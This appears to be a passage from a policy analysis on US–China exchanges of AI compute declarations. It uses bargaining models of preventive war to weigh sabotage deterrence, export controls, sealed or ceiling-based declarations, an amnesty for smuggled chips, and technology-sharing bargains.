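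A very weak state doesn't fight either, because it would probably lose. With these numbers, a state whose odds are below 0.3 keeps the peace even if it expects to be helpless in the next period. The strong state in the last row is the most sensitive. It goes to war over a fall of only five points, because it already expects most of the prize and one generous period would hardly make up for a permanent loss. So if a declaration suggested that China was catching up, the model would imply a risk of preventive action by Washington.

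The results also depend on the rising state making the largest concession it can. If it gave up only half the prize in the first period, peace in the second row would be worth 1.85 to the declining state instead of 2.35, and the declining state would fight. A leader that answers a rival's declaration with more pressure moves toward a smaller concession.

A second declaration, a year after the first, would show how the ratio of American to Chinese compute is changing. At the latest growth rates, 2.5-fold a year for China and 2.6-fold for the world, an American lead of 7 to 1 would become about 7.3 to 1, which hardly suggests that Beijing is running out of time to act. Declarations of chip production would look much worse for Beijing, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 unless it can get foreign memory. Quarterly figures would keep Washington's estimates current,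 but they could give Beijing a regular measure of how far it is falling behind.

Compute ratios are not odds of winning a war, though, and both countries have nuclear weapons. In the example, a state with odds of 0.4 gains nothing by fighting once *c* reaches 0.4, and a nuclear war would push *c* far higher. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

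Fearon himself doubts that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues, by Rendall and colleagues' account, that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear deterrent, and *p*₂ never falls very far. But Beijing's response would depend on whether its leaders believe this.

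### Uncertainty about a rival's progress

A government chooses how many chips to buy, whereas the rising state in Fearon's model grows whether it wants to or not. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that when a build-up is a choice, a state that knows its rival is watching will avoid one that would provoke an attack. In their model, preventive war results from uncertainty, because the rival sees only imperfect signs of a build-up and may attack a state that isn't building anything. They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was aimed at weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

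A verified declaration of China's compute could prevent an attack based on a mistaken belief that China has a secret cluster. This is the best theoretical argument that disclosure would discourage preventive action, and it is strongest when suspicion is high. But the declaration would have to be complete, and Beijing has a reason not to declare smuggled chips.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) examined programmes that take years, such as the development of a nuclear bomb. The rival has imperfect intelligence about the programme's progress, and is more tempted to attack as it comes to believe that success is near. Chip totals would be poor evidence of how close a country is to superintelligence. An official who relied on them could badly underestimate progress, since a developer can make a breakthrough without adding a chip, or badly overestimate it, since a country can double its chips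 to serve customers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They argued that the threat of preventive action could keep the peace, an idea they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarises the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on the chips and power plants it needs for training. If every government knows this, none will try to develop superintelligence alone.

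The three made the same case to a wider audience in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that a country on the verge of superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals. They did not expect deterrence to maintain itself. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, they wanted the two governments to communicate, verify each other's activities and develop better means of sabotage. They also wanted companies to build data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

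AI Frontiers argues that the threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell how far the other has got, which is hard to observe. A government could miss a dangerous project, or it may misread a harmless one and attack without cause. A chip declaration would solve only a small part of this problem. From the total, a government could tell which rival had the capacity for a bid for dominance. That rival is the United States, with a lead of seven to one, so disclosure would confirm that China had more reason to prepare sabotage.

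The nuclear analogy is also weaker than it sounds. During the Cold War, each side threatened to respond to an attack, which everyone would recognise. Under MAIM, a government threatens to respond to progress in a laboratory, so it has to decide how much progress is too much. The two governments have never agreed on such a threshold, and disclosing chip totals would not establish one.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Two of the three have since suggested alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its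 AI sector resilient enough to ride out a rival's breakthrough or attack. In terms of Fearon's model, resilience keeps *p*₂ from falling. It also makes a list of sites less useful to an attacker, since destroying one site would achieve less.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies another weakness in the threat of preventive action. Covert sabotage is the mildest form of that threat, but AI may greatly improve surveillance and cyber defence. If developers learned to keep saboteurs out, a rival's only remaining option would be missile strikes on data centres, which would risk nuclear escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually let developers advance without big data centres. A rival would then learn less from a list of such sites about where the danger was.

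### Data centres built to be destroyed

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, included a version of this threat in a proposed treaty. *AI 2040* recommends the treaty but does not forecast it. The United States and China would declare the number and location of their AI chips, let each other inspect the sites, and delay superintelligence until 2040. If the deal collapsed, each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built under it.

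Kokotajlo explained the mechanism in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. In case someone found a way round the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in one such as Canada. Either government could then seize the other's sites without firing missiles at the suburbs of Washington or Beijing. Kokotajlo expects that the operators would destroy their own chips before letting a rival capture them. He wants the destruction to kill few people but do so much economic damage that nobody would resort to it in a dispute over tariffs.

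Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. The fear of retaliation that stopped each side from attacking in the Cold War would here stop a government from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. If the United States broke the deal, China could either keep its computing industry and race, or destroy both countries' industries. Forethought adds that the destruction would have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheating state could quickly rebuild.

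China's choice would be even harder because a trailing state that has used a treaty to catch up has the most to lose by enforcing it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each also stores some older chips out of the other's reach, and the United States leads in these by 80 to 8. If China carried out the threat, its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

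The treaty would also make failure more dangerous. Forethought calculates from the project's estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year without the treaty would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. An inspector who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late. Fudenberg and Koh similarly concluded that firms stop holding back if they can hide their progress for too long.

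Kokotajlo concedes that a government might lose its nerve, but replies that it would do so only if it thought the other side's project was probably safe, which would still be better than a race with no inspections. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman worries instead that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to seize or destroy them first, perhaps because of a false alarm. Missiles on submarines are stabilising because they can survive a first strike, which these data centres could not.

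One part of the plan does address Fearon's commitment problem. The United States would keep its lead in compute but publish its methods, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. Fearon noted that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. If both countries knew the same methods, a given chip ratio would be less frightening.

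### What Beijing could do

Cyber sabotage is the cheapest of Beijing's direct options and the easiest to deny. An attacker might corrupt training data or introduce small errors into calculations. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they lose only the work since the last copy if they notice an error quickly, but an error they miss for weeks could ruin the run. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. The United States also has several leading developers, so an attack on one might only help its competitors. Disclosing a compute total would do little to help hackers, who need to know about software and staff accounts.

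Pressure on Taiwan could narrow the gap far more. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so a blockade would stop most of the growth in American compute. If Huawei's chips were the only addition to either country's late 2025 stock, and Huawei kept making 880,000 H100e a year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from seven to one to about three to one in three years. In practice, factories outside Taiwan would supply the United States with some chips.

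But the Chinese economy would suffer more from the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Its analysts used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model both a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies. The estimate covers only chip supply, and a blockade could also bring sanctions or war with the United States, so China would risk severe harm by using one to narrow the compute gap. Rendall and colleagues argue, more plausibly, that an AI race could turn a Taiwan crisis that began for other reasons into a war.

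China's control of minerals is easier to use. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors, hard drives and precision machinery. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and some foreign carmakers halted production within weeks. That October it announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in Busan. The United States in turn suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

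Mineral controls would hurt American data centres slowly and indirectly, so they are a poor way to prevent a breakthrough. But Beijing can tighten them a little, see how Washington responds and loosen them again. If a declaration led to new American export controls, mineral controls would be the most likely of the three responses. Beijing has used them before, and they risk neither a war nor a large part of China's economy.

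### Totals and locations

Disclosing a national compute total affects a rival's motive to attack, while disclosing a list of sites also affects its ability to do so. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and describes attacks on them as plausible once armed forces depend on AI. Besides bombing a site, an adversary could interfere with its supplies or encourage local opposition to the power lines and water projects it needs.

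Fearon's analysis of surprise attacks shows how a list of locations could weaken crisis stability. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. A will attack unless its share of the prize is more than 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1), and B will attack unless A's share is less than 0.6 (0.5 + 0.1), so a share of 0.55 would keep the peace. If an exchange of locations made surprise more valuable, changing the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.4, no share would keep the peace, because it would have to be both more than 0.6 and less than 0.5.

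Fearon doubted that surprise often matters this much. He found that even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason that one side would always want to attack. Surprise matters even less for data centres, because destroying them would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact. China's computing capacity is also spread out. Huawei's site at Horinger holds about 3 per cent of the official total for September, so an attacker would have to destroy at least 16 sites of that size to eliminate half the total.

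Large sites are hard to hide in any case, as Horinger shows. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips by finding the big data centres and tracing other chips through sales records. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000 H100e, or nearly four sites like Horinger.

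The greater danger comes from disclosing details that satellites can't supply. A list that identified the site of a country's most advanced training run, or the site its armed forces rented, would let a saboteur concentrate on a single building. Inspectors could learn the same details during a visit. The site lists in the INF treaty carried less risk because they covered missiles that both sides were about to destroy, whereas neither the United States nor China plans to scrap its data centres.

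### Export controls as prevention

The United States has already taken a mild form of preventive action by restricting chip sales, partly because it expects China to use the chips to erode the American lead. Feith testified that this advantage will last only if policy preserves it, which is how a state that fears decline reasons. Controls harm the United States far less than a war would, so a small expected decline is enough to justify them. Unlike a victory in Fearon's model, controls don't end the contest, and Washington has to keep revising them.

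If chip controls delay the leader's decline by worsening China's future prospects, they give Beijing more reason to act now. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that Beijing would see stricter controls as a breach of the understanding reached at Busan. It also argues that the further behind China believes itself to be, the greater its incentive for sabotage. The model supports the argument about sabotage only if China expects to fall further behind and still has a reasonable chance of success.

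The standard warning is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in storage. Its leaders could calculate when the navy would run out of fuel, and they attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the embargo began. China's position is less desperate because accelerators work for years, whereas oil can be burned only once, so export controls slow the growth of China's stock without shrinking it. China's dwindling stockpile of foreign memory chips is more like Japan's oil, but Chinese manufacturers are already learning to make a substitute.

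### Does Beijing see a closing window?

There is little public evidence that China's leaders think they must act before the compute gap becomes permanent. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, the technology that would make a permanent gap most dangerous. China Books Review asserts that Chinese intelligence is directing its full force against Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. Even if this is true, spying on a rival that is ahead is a way to catch up, which is different from sabotaging it.

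Beijing's decisions suggest that it is willing to wait. Holding back H200s to protect domestic manufacturers makes sense if officials expect those manufacturers to improve, and the modest computing target for 2030 also suggests patience. In Fearon's terms, a state that expects its odds of winning to rise has no reason to fight now.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi's objection to "unilateral absolute advantages" is the closest thing to contrary evidence. It shows that Beijing dislikes the idea of a lasting American lead, but the phrase is stock diplomatic language and could apply to missile defence or trade as easily as to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint, but he is not a member of the government.

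China's reaction to the latest American controls was also restrained. Xi still met Trump three days after Washington announced them, and agreed to draw up a plan for strategic stability. But covert sabotage would not show up in a diplomatic record, and Chinese leaders may say different things in private.

The Chinese government's view could change quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to blocking a Claude model with export controls. If Chinese leaders came to believe in superintelligence just as suddenly, they might interpret the same compute figures very differently.

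## Which forms of disclosure the weaker side might accept

Beijing would have to agree to any exchange of compute figures, and weaker states have often refused to show a rival what they have. The rival can offer them less in negotiations if it knows how weak they are, and can attack more effectively if it knows what they have and where they keep it. A form of disclosure that addresses one of these worries may not address the other.

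### Why weakness is worth hiding

Suppose again that two states dispute a prize worth 1 and that a war would cost each of them 0.1. The weaker state's chance of winning is either 0.2 or 0.4, and only the weaker state knows which. It will accept no less than 0.1 of the prize if its chance is 0.2, and no less than 0.3 if its chance is 0.4. The stronger state can make one final offer, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent probability that the weaker state's chance is 0.4.

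The weaker state would accept an offer of 0.3 whatever its odds, leaving the stronger state with 0.7. An offer of 0.1 would leave the stronger state with 0.9 if the weaker state accepted, but there is a 60 per cent chance that it would lead to a war worth only 0.5 to the stronger state. The lower offer is therefore worth 0.66 on average, so the stronger state offers 0.3. A weaker state with odds of 0.2 then gets three times what it would get if its rival knew its odds.

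Secrecy works less well against a confident rival. If the stronger state put the chance at 40 per cent, the gamble would be worth 0.74 to it, and it would offer the weaker side only 0.1. A weaker side with odds of 0.4 would then want to prove its strength, and once states with those odds did so, any that stayed silent would look weak. Secrecy therefore works only as long as states with odds of 0.4 also have some reason to keep quiet.

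Andrew Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models states that arm to improve their bargaining position and are unsure how much of a race the other side can afford. By that logic, a state that reveals it can't keep up invites its rival to hold out for better terms. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) shows that states would create such uncertainty even if none existed at first. If a rival were sure that a state would arm heavily, it would make concessions, and the state could save money by secretly not arming. The rival would foresee this and stop conceding, which would make arming worthwhile again. Each side therefore keeps the other unsure of how heavily it has armed, which creates some risk of war.

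The weaker side may also fear that disclosure would help an attacker. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argued that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance can also endanger the state that provides it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites their argument, but in its model of an AI pause, monitoring uses resources without endangering the monitored state. Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would help an attacker. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Saddam Hussein's security services, among other targets, and a few weeks later American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

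### Open Skies, refused and accepted

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their armed forces and let the other side photograph them from the air. Khrushchev told Eisenhower the same day that he considered the plan espionage.

Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal was a poor trade for Moscow. Soviet agents could already buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, while Washington knew very little about Soviet forces. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father thought the Americans were looking for targets and would start a war sooner if they discovered how defenceless the Soviet Union was against air attack. Eisenhower said years afterwards that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse, so the offer was at least partly propaganda.

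Russia accepted a limited form of disclosure in 1992, when more than twenty countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies. Each country had a quota of flights, the cameras could show nothing smaller than about 30 centimetres, and the host country's own staff flew on the aircraft. American satellites had already been photographing Russia for three decades, so the flights exposed little new. (The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.) Declaring chips could likewise become easier for Beijing to accept as outsiders get better at finding data centres and tracing sales, because it will have less secrecy to lose.

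### Why China keeps its warhead numbers secret

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Its diplomats say openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and they cite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would happily join the US–Russian talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

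Li Bin of Tsinghua University has given a more technical reason, arguing that ambiguity about numbers helps protect a small nuclear force. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile it has located. If China has 20 missiles and the attacker has located them all, it has a 36 per cent chance of destroying every one. If China might have five more that the attacker hasn't found, the attacker can't count on escaping retaliation, however accurate its weapons are. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu Riqiang, 2013) describes Chinese nuclear strategy as relying on this kind of doubt.

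That argument has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated it at more than 600 warheads in 2024, and China still publishes no number, so habit or bargaining probably explains part of the secrecy.

A country has less need to keep its computing total secret because accelerators, unlike nuclear weapons, don't deter an attack by being able to survive it. Beijing seems to see the difference, since it publishes a national computing total but doesn't list sites or chip types.

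### The supercomputer ranking that China left and rejoined

The Top500 ranking of supercomputers, published twice a year since 1993, is the closest thing to a voluntary compute declaration. Some people treat it as a measure of a nation's technological prowess, as Fortune's *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) noted.

Around 2021, China stopped entering its fastest machines in the ranking of the world's top supercomputers. By then Washington had put the manufacturer Sugon and the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which houses the Sunway machines, on its export blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Chinese engineers kept building, and OceanLight and Tianhe-3 appeared in scientific papers submitted for a computing prize but never in the ranking. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has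 said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention.

China's OceanLight supercomputer reportedly exceeded 1 EFLOPS on the TOP500 ranking's test in 2021, when the official leader, Japan's Fugaku, scored 0.44. China gave up a first place it could probably have claimed, so prestige mattered less to it than the risk of further sanctions.

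In June 2026 a previously unlisted Chinese machine called LineShine entered the TOP500 supercomputer list at number one with 2.198 EFLOPS, ahead of the American El Capitan at 1.809 (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)). Addison Snell, who runs a firm that analyses the supercomputer market, told Reuters that the machine's disclosure was surprising but its speed was not.

Disclosure had become less risky. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, so Washington has no Western supplier to cut off, and the project reportedly took no public money, which makes publicity less awkward for the government. Its operators also withheld the most sensitive details, including which company designed the processor and which factory made it, though one research firm attributes the design to Huawei.

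The ranking also suited LineShine because it is based on a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic, where having only general-purpose processors and no AI accelerators does little harm. On a mixed-precision test that is closer to AI training, LineShine came fourth, with 7.92 EFLOPS to El Capitan's 16.7. That score is public too, so the operators did not hide every unflattering result.

A trailing state seems to publish information that makes it look good, as long as its rival can't use it to cut off its supplies, though one ranking is weak evidence for a general rule. A full compute declaration would meet neither condition, because it would show China far behind and list Nvidia chips whose supply Washington could try to stop. Voluntary entries also cover very little of a country's compute. LineShine's mixed-precision score equals less than half a per cent of China's official computing total for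 the same month.

### What each side would give and get

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" should move from opacity to more transparency (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He was talking about incidents, but the No. 2 power has more to lose from transparency about chips. The two governments could reduce that loss in several ways, each with some disadvantage for Washington.

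| Design | What China would gain | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential exchange | No public embarrassment | A figure it could show to Congress, companies and allies |
| A ceiling instead of an exact total | Doubt about how weak it really is | A precise measure of how well export controls work |
| Large sites only | Silence about small and scattered stocks | Knowledge of those stocks |
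| Regular reports | Early warning of an American surge | Some secrecy about its own expansion |
| Amnesty for smuggled chips | Safe use of perhaps 660,000 H100e | Punishment of the companies that hold them |
| Assurances or shared technology | Protection against exploitation, or useful knowledge | Freedom to add pressure, or part of its lead |

### Public, confidential or sealed

A confidential exchange would spare Beijing public embarrassment but still weaken its bargaining position, because Washington would learn the figure. It might help race stability, since no ministry or chipmaker could publicly cite an official ratio to argue for a crash programme. It would do little about accident risk, because the companies that decide how long to test a model would not see the figures unless their governments passed them on, and sharing them that widely would make a leak more likely.

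The two governments could also publish some of the information and exchange the rest confidentially, as Washington and Moscow did in START I, where a separate classified agreement covered coordinates and site diagrams. A list of data centres could then be kept from the public, but the rival's military planners would still see it.

Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten (2019) proposed a sealed declaration to deal with that problem, with North Korea in mind. The declaring state lists all its sites and stocks, uses a mathematical function to turn each entry into a short code, and hands over only the codes. Nobody can work out an entry from its code, but if the state later alters an entry, it will no longer match the code. As relations improve, the state reveals the entries one group at a time, and inspectors visit the sites.

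If one entry in ten were false, inspectors who checked 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. They could not find a site that the state had left off the list. This form would appeal to China because it would reveal information only as fast as Washington kept its side of the bargain. Washington would have to wait for information it wanted at once. Of the three forms, this one does the least harm to crisis stability, because a code doesn't show an attacker where the sites are.

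Some checks would not require a country to disclose its total compute. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes tools that would let a data centre's owner prove a narrow claim, such as that its chips are running finished models and not training new ones, without revealing the models, the data or unrelated details of the site. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats part of a computation to see whether the results match. Power meters might also help detect large training runs, which make thousands of chips draw power in synchronised peaks.

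IFP wants the US government and industry to develop such tools through a verification consortium, build a fully verifiable data centre, and discuss with China which methods each would use and where. This asks less of Beijing than disclosing how much compute it has. But IFP says the tools are immature, with barely 50 people working on them worldwide, and that they help only if each side is confident the other has no large hidden data centres. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to look for foreign compute and the Commerce Department to keep a registry of American chips, neither of which needs China's consent.

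### A ceiling instead of a total

In the earlier example, a planner in Washington thought China had between 1 and 6 million H100e and planned for 5.5 million. When China proved that it had 2.5 million, the planning figure fell by 3 million. If China had proved only that it had no more than 3 million, even a planner who assumed the worst would have cut the figure by 2.5 million, five-sixths of the reduction that the exact total produced.

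If Beijing disclosed only a ceiling on its number of AI chips, it would keep most of the benefit of secrecy, because Washington still couldn't tell whether it had 1 million or 3 million. The ceiling would not give an attacker any targets. It would tell American officials less than an exact total would about whether their export controls were working, and some of them would care more about that than about the last half-million chips. It would be no easier to verify than an exact total, since in both cases China would have to show that it wasn't hiding any chips.

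At the past year's rate of growth, a stock of 2.5 million H100e would reach a ceiling of 3 million in about ten weeks, so the ceiling would have to rise on a schedule. A schedule that ran for several years would in effect limit how much compute China could add. It would calm Washington more than a short one, but Beijing would accept it only if the United States adopted a matching schedule. The American schedule might be worth more to China than an exact figure for current US compute, because it would show how far ahead the United States could get.

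### Every cluster, or the big ones first

The most detailed draft of a chip declaration comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each country to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

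The proposed agreement sets the line at 16 chips because a cluster of that size costs about $500,000, more than hobbyists spend, and would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24, would have been illegal.

The plan by Scher and colleagues would expose China more than any other design in the table, because even a university with three smuggled servers would have to register them. But China would also get far more in return, since American developers would have to stop their largest training runs, and Beijing and Washington would each hold a veto on the council that ran the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan cedes the American technological lead and that neither government has the political will for it. They think a voluntary register would fail because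 each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

They also discuss starting with the largest sites. Countries might declare those above 100,000 H100e within 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30. China might have little to declare at the higher threshold. Huawei's site at Horinger had about 81,000 H100e in August, while Colossus 2 in Tennessee has nearly 1.2 million. Beijing would probably like a rule that made the United States reveal more than China did.

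A threshold of 100,000 would be too high to reassure anyone about secret training, though. A site just below it could perform 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, in about a month. A site just below 10,000 would take more than nine months. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites of that size already, so Beijing would give up little secrecy by declaring them. Inspectors could also begin right away. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they would need permission to enter but no new technology to count chips and install cameras.

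A list of large sites would do less than a ceiling to stabilize the race, because it would leave Washington unsure of China's total. But it would do more to reduce accident risk, because developers train the most capable models at large sites, and inspectors already there could later check how the chips were being used. A government could evade the list by spreading its chips among smaller buildings. The draft bans such splitting, but Scher and colleagues warn that declaring in stages would give a dishonest government more time to move its chips.

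### One report or many

A single declaration might correct an exaggerated fear, but it can't support an agreement to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lasting lead a firm gains by secretly racing equals the time before detection multiplied by the difference between its speed and the safe speed. If the safe speed is half of full speed, a firm that races undetected at full speed for six months gains three months of full-speed progress. Reporting every 90 days would cut that gain to about six weeks, but only if the reports reveal the cheating, which a list of chips alone might not do.

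Even a fixed interval becomes less safe over time if both sides keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause development, and compute doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated at full speed would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. Gan calculates that the governments can sustain the pause for about 19 months, after which deterring a breakout would require more monitoring than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to almost 32 months.

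These durations depend on invented payoffs and on figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so month 19 is not a reliable date for planning. The general trend, that inspectors have less time to catch a violation as stocks grow, is more reliable.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause is therefore easier to police while China is far behind, but that is also when Beijing has the least reason to want one. Beijing would at least learn of a sudden American expansion from regular reports, though they would also show any further decline in China's position.

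### An amnesty for smuggled chips

Beijing can't publish a complete list of China's chips without exposing the companies that hold smuggled ones. Washington could remove that obstacle by offering an amnesty, under which it would not blacklist a company for any chip the company declared by a certain date.

The Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way. A country that joins must declare and destroy its chemical weapons, but it faces no penalty for having owned them. In November 2011 Libya's new government declared chemical munitions that Muammar Gaddafi's government had concealed, and inspectors added them to the stocks awaiting destruction. An amnesty for chips is harder to justify because their owners would keep them. It would reward successful smuggling by making it lawful to use as much computing power as eight sites like Horinger provide.

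Washington would give up less than this suggests, since it has no practical way to recover chips already in China. The bigger danger is that smugglers would hurry to bring in more before the deadline and would expect another amnesty later. To reduce this danger, Washington could set a cutoff date in the past and refuse to protect any chip that Nvidia's records show was sold after it. Smugglers could still bring in older chips from Malaysia or Singapore, but that supply is limited.

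The two governments would also disagree about what Washington could do with the list. American investigators would want to use the serial numbers to trace smuggling routes, but Chinese companies would then lose their suppliers and regret having declared anything. Washington could promise not to use the numbers this way, but members of Congress who have spent years investigating DeepSeek would be unlikely to accept ignoring the best evidence it had ever received.

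### What the leader could offer in return

Kydd's second model, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), explains how a state can show that it doesn't intend to exploit a rival: it makes a gesture that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to make. Declaring first would hardly qualify, because an American total would advertise American strength. A promise not to tighten export controls in response to China's figures for, say, two years would be more convincing, because Washington would be giving something up. It would also protect race stability by limiting the American reaction, which is the greatest weakness of any disclosure. But Congress or a new president could break the promise after Beijing had released its figures and could no longer take them back.

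Offering more Nvidia chips would be a weak inducement, since Beijing is already keeping about 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong. It would probably prefer memory chips and chipmaking equipment, which would help Chinese factories but are what Washington is least willing to sell. IFP estimates that tighter controls on chips and equipment could raise the American compute advantage from about 10 to one to well over 100 to one, and it hopes to use the bigger lead as leverage in talks. But a growing gap might instead make Beijing less willing to disclose its compute, because doing so would help verify its own decline.

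The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, doubts that Washington should offer anything. It argues that methods of counting and capping weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology, and that China, which is behind, gains if everyone else slows down. If that is right, Beijing has an interest in declarations only if they lead to limits on both sides.

The leader could also share technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states whose research may eventually produce a transformative form of AI but can also cause accidents that hurt both. In the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes for good. The laggard gets useful technology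 without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. Non-nuclear states made a similar bargain when they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard would work better than paying it, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to go on sharing. With payments, the leader would have no reason to continue once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that had received one large payment could go back to racing. According to *The IAEA Solution*, the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

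When ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. When they are more valuable, as they are to a country that wants AI in its factories, the laggard would keep racing however far behind it was, and a deal may require a gap of the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might still win. If it is two discoveries behind, both sides prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its knowledge than make the deal, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

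In the model, the gap is in knowledge, and both sides know its size from the start. If the leader were unsure of the size, a laggard three discoveries behind would have good reason to appear only two behind, because an honest declaration could end the deal. Sealing the declaration would only postpone the problem, since the leader could stop sharing once it learned the true gap.
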